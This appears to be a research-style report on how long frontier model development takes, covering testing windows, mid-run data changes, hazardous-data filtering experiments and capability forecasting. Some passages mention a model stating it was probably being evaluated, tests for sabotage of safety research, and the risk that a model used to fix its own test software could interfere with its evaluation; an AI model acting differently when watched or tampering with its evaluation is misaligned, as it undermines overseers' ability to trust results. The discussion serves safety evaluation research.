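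For frontier models the evidence is indirect. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.6 went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining, but doesn't say how long this took. The model's public internet data ends in May 2025, as does that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 73 days earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which also share a cutoff, came out 84 days apart. If the later model in each pair reused the earlier one's base, all the new work was post-training and testing.

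That suggests the two stages take ten to twelve weeks together, but the estimate could be too high or too low. Neither company has confirmed that the models share a base model. The work took longer than the gap between releases if the developer started post-training the second model before releasing the first, and less time if the developer left the base model idle for a while or held back a finished model.

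### Testing

Developers run most dangerous capability evaluations themselves and seldom say how long they took. Outside testers disclose dates more readily. miclchen collected the testers' statements with Claude's help and spot-checked them, but asks readers who need certainty to check the originals. The Claude Opus 4.6 entry matches Anthropic's system card. METR is a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation, and UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

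| Model | Tester | Stated window | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | February 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Less than a week | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days | 24 November 2025 |
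| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | April 2026 |

These cases may not be typical, because they are only the ones in which somebody stated a length. Even the parties to a single test can measure its length differently, as the two figures for o3 and o4-mini show.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for evaluations, describes the same minimum as often necessary for substantially novel systems. Every testing window in the table is shorter. The longest was METR's for GPT-5, which lasted 17 working days, from receiving a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 to sharing preliminary results on 1 August. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 lasted six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April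 2026.

The comparison is a little unfair to the developers. The code's figure is for how long an evaluation should take, and a developer may run its own tests for weeks before and after an outside tester has access. For GPT-5, exactly 20 working days passed between METR's first access and the release, though it isn't clear whether METR could use the model for all of them. Still, an outside tester with three working days has to choose a narrow question. UK AISI used its time with Claude Opus 4.6 to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Because that is a question about behaviour, even a clear answer would not have been a dangerous capability result.

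A short testing period can also end without a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. In early tests, the model often stated that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo judged that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, and gave no formal assessment.

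Some tests take too long to run in the last days before a release. To judge the biological risk of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Because these tests take longer, it ran them on an earlier checkpoint with its safeguards removed. It then compared that checkpoint's automated test scores with the final model's and concluded that the two had comparable risk-relevant abilities. This saves time before release, but the results of the slow tests apply to the released model only if the automated tests reliably show whether the two differ.

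Anthropic says its quick tests have become a weaker guide. The model largely saturated the automated biology tests for the next safety level, meaning that its scores were too high to show that it lacked the abilities they test for, so the biological assessment relied mostly on slow methods. The model also saturated all of the company's current cyberattack evaluations. More capable models therefore need more of the slowest testing, while the time available for it seems to be shrinking.

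According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic staff working under time pressure used the model extensively to repair the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with harmful aims could in principle use such work to interfere with its own evaluation. Anthropic thinks the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it found no evidence that the model had such aims. But it warns that teams working to compressed timelines "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Giving the model more of the work can shorten testing, but it also makes the results depend more on the model.

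### Low, middle and high totals

The table below adds up the stages in days.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (assumed) | 3 | 14 | 30 |
| Pretraining | 47 | 90 | 262 |
| Post-training | 9 | 65 | 84 |
| Testing | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| **L** | **62** | **177** | **404** |

The low total of about two months combines the Olmo 3 calendar with UK AISI's three working days of testing. It is probably too short for a frontier model, since Olmo 3 is small by comparison and its developers had the recipe ready. A company with a very large cluster could still finish pretraining in less than the 47 days assumed here.

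The middle estimate of the total is a little under six months. It adds 90 days of pretraining, as for Apertus, 65 days of post-training (the 73 days between the two Claude models, less eight for testing) and SecureBio's eight days of testing. The estimate may be too long, because post-training and testing overlap, or too short, because the largest frontier pretraining runs may well last longer than 90 days. The median interval between knowledge cutoff and release was four months, which is consistent with a total of nearly six if developers add newer data after fixing the pretraining data.

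The high total of about 13 months assumes that pretraining lasts as long as Epoch AI's economic limit allows, post-training fills the whole 84 days between the two OpenAI models, and testing takes the 20 business days (four weeks) in the EU code. This total errs on the long side, because few models are likely to be slow at every stage and the 84 days already include some testing. It is still plausible, because preparation and pretraining take less than ten months in this column, and GPT-4 finished training 11 months after most of its data ended.

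Pretraining makes up at least half of L in all three columns, so it offers the most room for shortening the lag. If a developer with the middle calendar doubled its chips, L would fall from 177 days to 132 at best. Testing for 28 days instead of 8 would lengthen L by only 11%, to 197 days, but the extra days would come when the model is otherwise ready to sell, which may be why testers get so little time.

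## What can still be learned and changed while the run is under way?

The training software does not enforce a corpus freeze. The model reads its data in batches, so a team can replace any batch the model has not reached yet. Reflection AI kept a procedure for this even after compiling Beam's whole data sequence in advance. Other teams have changed their data mix several times in one run.

### Changing the mix during a run

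The fullest public record comes from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and publishes its training logs, including its mistakes. The team began training an 8-billion-parameter model on the best open data mix it knew of and planned to add better data as they became available.

| Tokens read | Mix | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.78 trillion | 93% web text from a dataset called DCLM, 6% code, 1% mathematics | Starting mix |
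| 3.78 to 4.78 trillion | About 70% high-quality web text and code, 30% papers, mathematics and reference sites | DCLM was running out |
| 4.78 to 11.1 trillion | Web text from another dataset, Nemotron-CC, plus code | The team had more training time than expected |
| 11.1 to 12.75 trillion | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% selected sources, some of them newly built | Time was running out |

The Marin team chose the mixes for about 70% of the tokens after training began. It had already used 37% of the tokens when it settled on Nemotron-CC, which supplied most of the finished model's data. In a case like this the preparation term in L is negative, because the team freezes the data after the first training step.

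The switches caused less trouble than the team feared. When the team moved to Nemotron-CC, it blended old and new sources for 2,000 steps, about 25 billion tokens, while raising the learning rate again. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, jumped and then settled slightly below its earlier level.

It was harder to tell which data would help if added late in the run. Marin tested candidates on copies of a mostly trained model, a method it took from Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Each copy trained briefly on about 70% original data and 30% new material while the learning rate fell. Scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles made the copies better at predicting similar text but worse at tasks. The team suspects these sources contain too few multiple-choice questions and similar examples, which are common on the open web. Adding a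 dataset of worked tasks fixed most of the problem.

Late changes can also be mistakes. In the last stage of Marin's later 32-billion-parameter run, a bundle of mathematics data turned out to contain questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test that the team used to evaluate the model. The team had already corrected the rule that should have removed them, but the cluster still held an older copy of the data. The team went back to the checkpoint from step 160,000 and repeated the stage with cleaner mathematics data and better shuffling. The repeat took 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the total for the finished model. According to Marin's training log *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, the final run of the 8-billion-parameter model also restarted from a slightly earlier checkpoint, because a team member had spoiled the previous attempt.

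Rewinding worked because the test questions had entered the training mix late. If they had been there from the first step, the team would have had no clean checkpoint to return to.

Larger developers make late changes too. While training Llama 3, Meta raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, reduced lower-quality sources, and added the newest data late to move the knowledge cutoff forward, according to its 2024 paper. The Allen Institute's mid-training of Olmo 3 was much smaller, with about 100 billion selected tokens, or less than 2% of the run.

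### Adding data is easier than removing it

Marin could stop using DCLM text, but its finished model had still trained on trillions of tokens of it. The main difficulty with hazardous material is likewise that a model can't skip text it has already trained on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that its filtering failed, and have to retrain from scratch. Three research groups have tested how much filtering achieves when the developer does it in time.

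In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data, which contained more instructions and specialist material. The researchers filtered the two datasets separately. A document went to the classifier only if it contained at least two terms from the blocklist, so more than 90% of documents passed after a word search alone. The classifier used 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model.

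The strictest filter dropped every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. A milder version used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the annealing data and removed only 5% of that data. A developer who adds data late has to filter it too, or the model may learn in the last weeks what the main filter kept out.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

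The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times longer than models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

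They also tested whether data added late in training could remove dangerous knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false content and mixed the results into the annealing data. This did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake papers increased the models' attention to biology in general, which helped them guess. A developer who finds dangerous knowledge late therefore can't count on removing it by adding false information.

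One caveat to these results is that the 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could run more steps. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. Another caveat is that their models were weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

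Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one without the documents that a classifier had flagged, and gave both the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of what the unfiltered model knew beyond chance:

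(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The effect looks small partly because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing. The experiment therefore can't show how much the same filter would lower a far more capable model's score.

Chen and colleagues also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to spot harmful text, and it did best of their classifiers on the test documents, slightly ahead of a small fine-tuned one. But to their surprise, when they added it to the small classifier as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They had no labelled real documents, so they had tested the classifiers on synthetic ones, and they suspect that real web pages look different. A developer can score a classifier before the run starts, but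 has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were about medicine, so filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. They either let the model read the flagged tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder. To measure the effect, they worked out how much computation an ordinary run would have needed to reach the same error on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens cut this effective computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Those models scored around chance on medical exams and lost a little ability in biology.

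The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size over the whole range, from 61 million parameters upwards. The filtered knowledge was also hard to restore. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo token replacement as to undo a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when data filtering began. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training than when it started at the beginning, and far less effective still when it started near the end. A developer who tightens the filter during a run can therefore expect some effect, but much less than the same filter would have had from the start.

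### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that anyone with a search tool that finds such papers could read them without a model. That is somewhat reassuring about a model that answers one question from one abstract, but less so about one that can read and combine hundreds of papers.

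Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but does not seem to work for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They cite one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, though model developers disclose too little about their filters for anyone to say why. Whether filtering suits hacking is also an open question, because defenders and attackers learn from much of the same material.

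The effect of scale is also unsettled. The largest model of known size in the three studies has 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but they say the trend might reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

### Training the removed data back in

Since adding material is easier than removing it, a developer could leave hazardous material out of the main run and add it later for a few users. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for people the developer trusts. Because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, they expect a developer could train the model on the missing material later at reasonable cost, while an attacker would still find this expensive.

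The drawback is that the developer then has to run several models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this approach model branching and note that it is inefficient if few people use some of the branches. They propose building the separation into a single run by giving each layer of the model a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Training on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. The operator can later switch off the module, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

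The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and papers, plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Switching off a module removed about as much ability as filtering the data would have, so one training run could replace five, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. In further tests, the method performed about as well as data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the test of resistance to fine-tuning was mild, because it used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used.

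A method like this would let a developer test the finished model before deciding who gets access to the virology module, though the developer would still have to label the virology texts before training. The method wouldn't help with a hazardous subject that nobody had thought to label. A company that publishes its model's parameters would also have to leave out the sensitive modules, since users could otherwise switch them on.

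*Deep Ignorance* mentions a cheaper option for companies that keep their models on their own computers. A filtered model can use whatever text it receives, so the company could give vetted users access to a database of restricted papers without any further training.

### Testing checkpoints before the run ends

This would matter less if the developer could foresee a dangerous capability. The developer can test any checkpoint it has saved. Marin kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps. In the longest phase of its 8-billion-parameter run, that was one every 250 billion tokens, or 2% of the run.

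A raw checkpoint from the middle of a run performs worse than its training so far would allow, though, because the learning rate is still high and the parameters keep moving around. Marin first dealt with this by lowering the learning rate for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps and measuring the model when the rate was lowest. It later switched to 2,000 of every 20,000 steps, which lowered the model's error on some kinds of text and raised it on others. Both schedules used a tenth of the steps for this. After moving to new hardware, the team instead tested a running average of the recent parameters, which didn't require lowering the learning rate. The averaged model's error was lower than the raw model's by a nearly constant amount.

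Marin measured general skill. For dangerous capabilities, the first company safety frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, including during a run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The companies have since revised all three documents.

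These rules lead to few tests within a run. Suppose a developer last tested a model that used a tenth of the effective compute planned for the next one, and the new run takes 90 days at a steady pace. A twofold rule calls for tests on days 18, 36 and 72. A fourfold rule calls for one on day 36, and a sixfold rule for one on day 54. Under the fourfold rule, the model trains for another 54 days after its test, and more than doubles its computation, without another required test. Post-training often adds little computation but a lot of ability, so a rule based on compute alone could miss that gain. This is presumably why two of the frameworks also had a time limit.

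Developers test several snapshots of a model, but most of those they have described come from post-training. For example, outside testers received checkpoints of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the last weeks before release. Pretraining was over by then, so the results could not affect the pretraining data.

### Why early results run low

The last part of a run can affect a model's capabilities more than its length suggests. Marin trained the final stage of its 32-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, at step 160,000. The first attempt scored 29% on HumanEval, a coding test, and the second scored 43%. Both had the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, and differed only in the data and the shuffling. Testing that checkpoint could not have shown the team which score to expect. A short extra stage that included synthetic mathematics raised the GSM8K score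 of Marin's smaller model from 51% to 61%.

The missing post-training probably matters more. Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models answered 23% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly straight after pretraining, and 66% after instruction tuning on about 122,000 examples. Much of that gain must come from learning how to answer such questions, since the tuning examples had the same format. But anyone who tested only the base model would have concluded that it could do almost nothing.

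Testers can get around this by briefly post-training a copy of the checkpoint, but that doesn't always work. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model responded badly to instruction tuning after its first cooldown, when the team lowered the learning rate. The team lowered the rate further over about 100 billion more tokens, and the results improved. An unfinished model may therefore need extra pretraining as well as post-training before its scores are informative. Testers also have less time to build tools and prompts for a checkpoint that will be out of date in a week.

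A checkpoint without safety training may also score higher than the released model on tests that count refusals as mistakes, because it may answer questions that the released model refuses. For dangerous capabilities, however, the errors that make a checkpoint look weaker than the finished model are likely to be larger. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this kind of gap with a safety buffer, so that a test would be triggered well before the model reached the dangerous level.

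### What an early warning can still change

A warning during the run gives the developer more time to prepare safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, stronger security for the model's parameters and checks on who may use it. *Deep Ignorance* quotes the model card for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google warned that revisions "in the next few months" could reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. All three companies were responding to uncertain evidence, and none of their responses required changing the pretraining data.

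The developer can also change the training that remains. It can leave risky material out of mid-training, avoid rewarding certain skills in reinforcement learning, and train the model to refuse. A developer that planned to publish the parameters can keep them private instead.

To remove what the model has already learned, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the harmful data. If those data were spread through the whole corpus, the only such checkpoint is the untrained model. In the invented calendar, pretraining runs from 15 March to 13 June, and a test on 20 April (day 36) comes 40% of the way through. If that test raises an alarm, the developer can tighten the filter for the rest of the run and still finish on 13 June, but on Rathi and Radford's figures this would have only about a tenth of the effect of filtering from the start. Or the developer can start again, which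 moves the end of pretraining to 19 July, ignoring the day or two needed to filter the data again.

Starting again would discard 36 days of computation. If the developer learned of the problem only from the final test on 2 September, a restarted pretraining run would end on 1 December, so the early test would save 135 days. But it would save this time only if a checkpoint with 40% of its training and no post-training gave a result alarming enough to justify abandoning the run.

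## Why do data choices rest on forecasts, and what are the forecasts made from?

A test during the run can reduce the cost of a bad data choice, but by then the developer has already made the choice. The argument that this choice rests on a forecast has three steps:

1. A filter works well only if the developer applies it before the model learns from the data.
2. Nobody can measure what the finished model can do until it exists.
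3. If the right filter depends on what the finished model will be able to do, the developer has to predict that.

The experiments on timing support the first step, and the second needs no evidence. The condition in the third step is doubtful, because a developer might manage without a prediction by following a fixed rule or testing filters on small models.

### Fixed rules and small trials

A developer could apply the same rule to every model, for instance by always removing text that a classifier marks as dangerous virology. Whether that is sensible depends on what the filter costs. Let p be the chance that the finished model would be dangerous without the filter, H the harm that would follow, e the share of that harm that the filter prevents, and K the cost of filtering, mainly in lost useful ability. Filtering is then worthwhile if

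p × e × H > K

If K is a thousandth of e × H, the developer should filter whenever p is above 0.1%, so it hardly needs a forecast. But if K is a fifth of e × H, it should filter only when p is above 20%, and a forecast that puts p somewhere between 5% and 50% doesn't settle whether to filter.

For biological weapons, K seems to be small, since the filtering experiments found little or no loss of general ability, but it is not zero. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens, and found that models that lost medical ability also lost some ability in biology. They also found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, which raises K. For hacking, K is probably much larger, because a filter would also remove what defenders need. A fixed rule is therefore a good answer to the argument for some hazards and a weak one for others.

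Even a fixed filtering rule involves some guesswork about the next model, because a rule that was strict enough for the last one may be too lax. Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering, and they leave open whether a model could work out something dangerous from harmless documents that pass the filter. A developer that leaves hazardous text in also relies on a forecast, even if nobody writes it down, that either the model will be too weak to use the text or later safeguards will hold.

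Small trial models can help estimate two of the four quantities, e and K. Rathi and Radford measured both, but they had trouble detecting the filter's effect even for medicine, their harmless stand-in. The smaller models were too weak for medical exams to show whether the filter had worked, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted medical text instead. Models of 1.8 billion parameters also did poorly on the exams when trained on ordinary web pages, so the researchers switched the training data to a collection of educational pages.

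Small trials are better at comparing corpora than at predicting how capable a model will be. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, and checked how often a small model could pick which of two corpora would produce the better large one. Models of 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Accuracy varied a good deal by test. Results on some science questions could be predicted from models that used a hundred-thousandth of the large models' computation, while results on a test of social common sense were hard to predict at every size.

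Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked the same 25 corpora by giving a small model expert solutions and recording how well it predicted each next word, instead of asking it to solve problems. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct steps. This method matched the accuracy of direct testing with roughly 10,000 times less computation. In principle, a developer could use the method to look for early signs of a hazardous skill, but that would require expert solutions to hazardous problems, which are the kind of text the developer is trying to keep away from the model.

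Both methods rank the candidates, but a ranking doesn't show whether the best-behaved candidate would still be dangerous, which a developer also needs to know when deciding about hazardous data. Trials therefore leave p unknown. Developers can estimate it from their last model's results, scaling laws, trends over time and expert judgement.

### Results from the previous model

When a developer freezes the corpus, the most direct evidence available is its last model's results on dangerous capability evaluations run after post-training. The developer can start from those results and add an allowance for progress, but it is difficult to decide how large the allowance should be.

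Training computation can be a misleading guide to a model's capabilities. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then allowed them to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

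Forecasting from training computation alone would have led people to expect GPT-5 to be weaker than GPT-4.5. Such changes in training can also happen within a single lag. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the computation used for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though it doubted that this could continue for much more than a year. At that rate, a developer with a 10-month lag would post-train its model with about 300 times as much computation as was usual when it froze the corpus.

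*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more systematic use of older results. The proposal concerns uplift trials, which can take months to plan, run and analyse. Researchers would run these trials on older models and then fit an equation:

uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is how much harmful uplift changes as the score on one public benchmark rises. Researchers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores without running a new trial. They would need a separate equation for each hazard, because benchmarks that predict biological risk may be useless for predicting cyberattack risk.

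The equation needs at least as many trials as it has coefficients, and slow trials produce few data points. It also assumes that the relationship found in weaker models holds for stronger ones. When a developer freezes the corpus, it doesn't yet know the new model's benchmark scores, so it would first have to predict them.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers train a series of small models of increasing size, fit the equation to their results, and use it to predict the performance of a much larger model.

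The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code. It fitted the following equation to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, C:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation. The prediction was highly accurate.

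OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, the coding test, from models with at most a thousandth of its computation. It registered the prediction before training finished, using only information that had been available before the run. Its equation for the pass rate was

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and the forecasts were close for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

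The six groups left out the 15 hardest problems because the method needs every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally. Nobody can estimate a pass rate from models that always fail. This seriously limits the method's use for dangerous capabilities, since small models will probably never show the skills that worry developers most. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

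In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) later measured how far such forecasts can reach, using 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a similar equation directly to accuracy on 12 benchmarks, then used it to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more computation. The average error was two percentage points, but it reached 5.6 points on school mathematics. They excluded small models that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy.

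*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts across larger gaps in computation. It used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and predicted how well the model trained with the most computation would solve mathematics problems from the results of models trained with less. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. When a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the fraction had to be nearer a thirtieth. Success over many attempts matters for misuse because a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 worked across a thousandfold gap, perhaps because the company had built its training methods to behave predictably at every size.

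A developer can realistically train ladders that meet these conditions. If the main run takes 90 days, a model with a hundredth of the computation would take less than a day on the same cluster. A model with 1/6.7 of the computation would take about 13 days, which is much harder to schedule on a busy cluster. Either way, the forecast covers only the skills that the ladder's models already show.

### Loss, single skills and gains from post-training

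Training loss is the easiest quantity to predict because it averages over a very large number of token predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that overall loss can follow a smooth curve while scores on single tasks improve, level off or get worse as models grow. The paper trains a neural network to predict task scores from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. Because the network needs the model's earlier scores, it is more useful for steering a training run than for choosing its data.

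A low loss does not guarantee any particular skill. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models on six difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. The models' ranking by loss on ordinary web text agreed only weakly with their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Their ranking by how well they predicted expert solutions reached 0.81, but only after the researchers had tuned the method on other tests. The weak result for loss is partly due to comparing models from different families with different post-training.

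Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion within a more controlled set of models. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell, moved up and down, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. Measuring the loss on a different kind of text could even reverse which of two corpora looked better.

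Krajewski and colleagues' small prediction errors may not conflict with this, because the two studies measured different things. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy from computation, using one training recipe and 12 popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues studied how accuracy changes with loss across a wider collection of tasks. A developer that keeps its recipe fixed can probably forecast many ordinary benchmarks well. It has less reason to expect accurate forecasts for a test of dangerous skills, because nobody chose that test for how smoothly its scores rise. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

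Specific knowledge is even harder to forecast, although it is what a filter targets. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) reports that there was no effective way to predict, before training, how much of a particular piece of knowledge a model would retain. It proposes a metric for this, calculated from the pretraining data, but a developer would still need to know which facts matter for a hazard.

Post-training adds a second source of uncertainty, which varies with the type of skill. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark they estimated a boundary, the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pretraining computation. Boundaries drawn from older models also fitted newer ones on four of the six benchmarks,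 where the share of models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In competition mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary.

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with these boundaries. Base models were already close to the boundary on tests that mostly need knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. If hazardous skills behave the same way, a developer can forecast what a model will know about dangerous viruses more easily than whether it can plan and correct an experiment. But they checked their boundaries only within the range of computation that the older models covered, so their results don't support a forecast for a model larger than any before it.

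Reinforcement learning might still be predictable once the base model is known. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, because they could train many small models and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

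Two findings make this less useful for hazards. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, so a test of the earlier model would have missed them. Shen and colleagues also could not estimate a model's eventual highest score from short runs, because the score was still climbing steadily.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is more optimistic about forecasting. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a reinforcement learning run that used 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve closely predicted the final result. But they found that performance levels off at different points for different training methods. A developer could use such a curve to plan safeguards during post-training, but when it freezes the corpus it has no early results to fit, and it may not yet know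 which method it will use.

### Trends over time

A forecaster can ignore the details of training and extrapolate a trend from past models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives several reasons to take such extrapolations seriously. Similar methods worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The computation used to train frontier models has grown fairly steadily, by about four to six times a year since 2010. Forecasters can also compare several trends and adjust their confidence according to how well the trends agree.

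Researchers often replace benchmarks that have become too easy, which interrupts the trend line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, they would improve by about 0.46 units during a 10-month lag, more than four-fifths of that difference.

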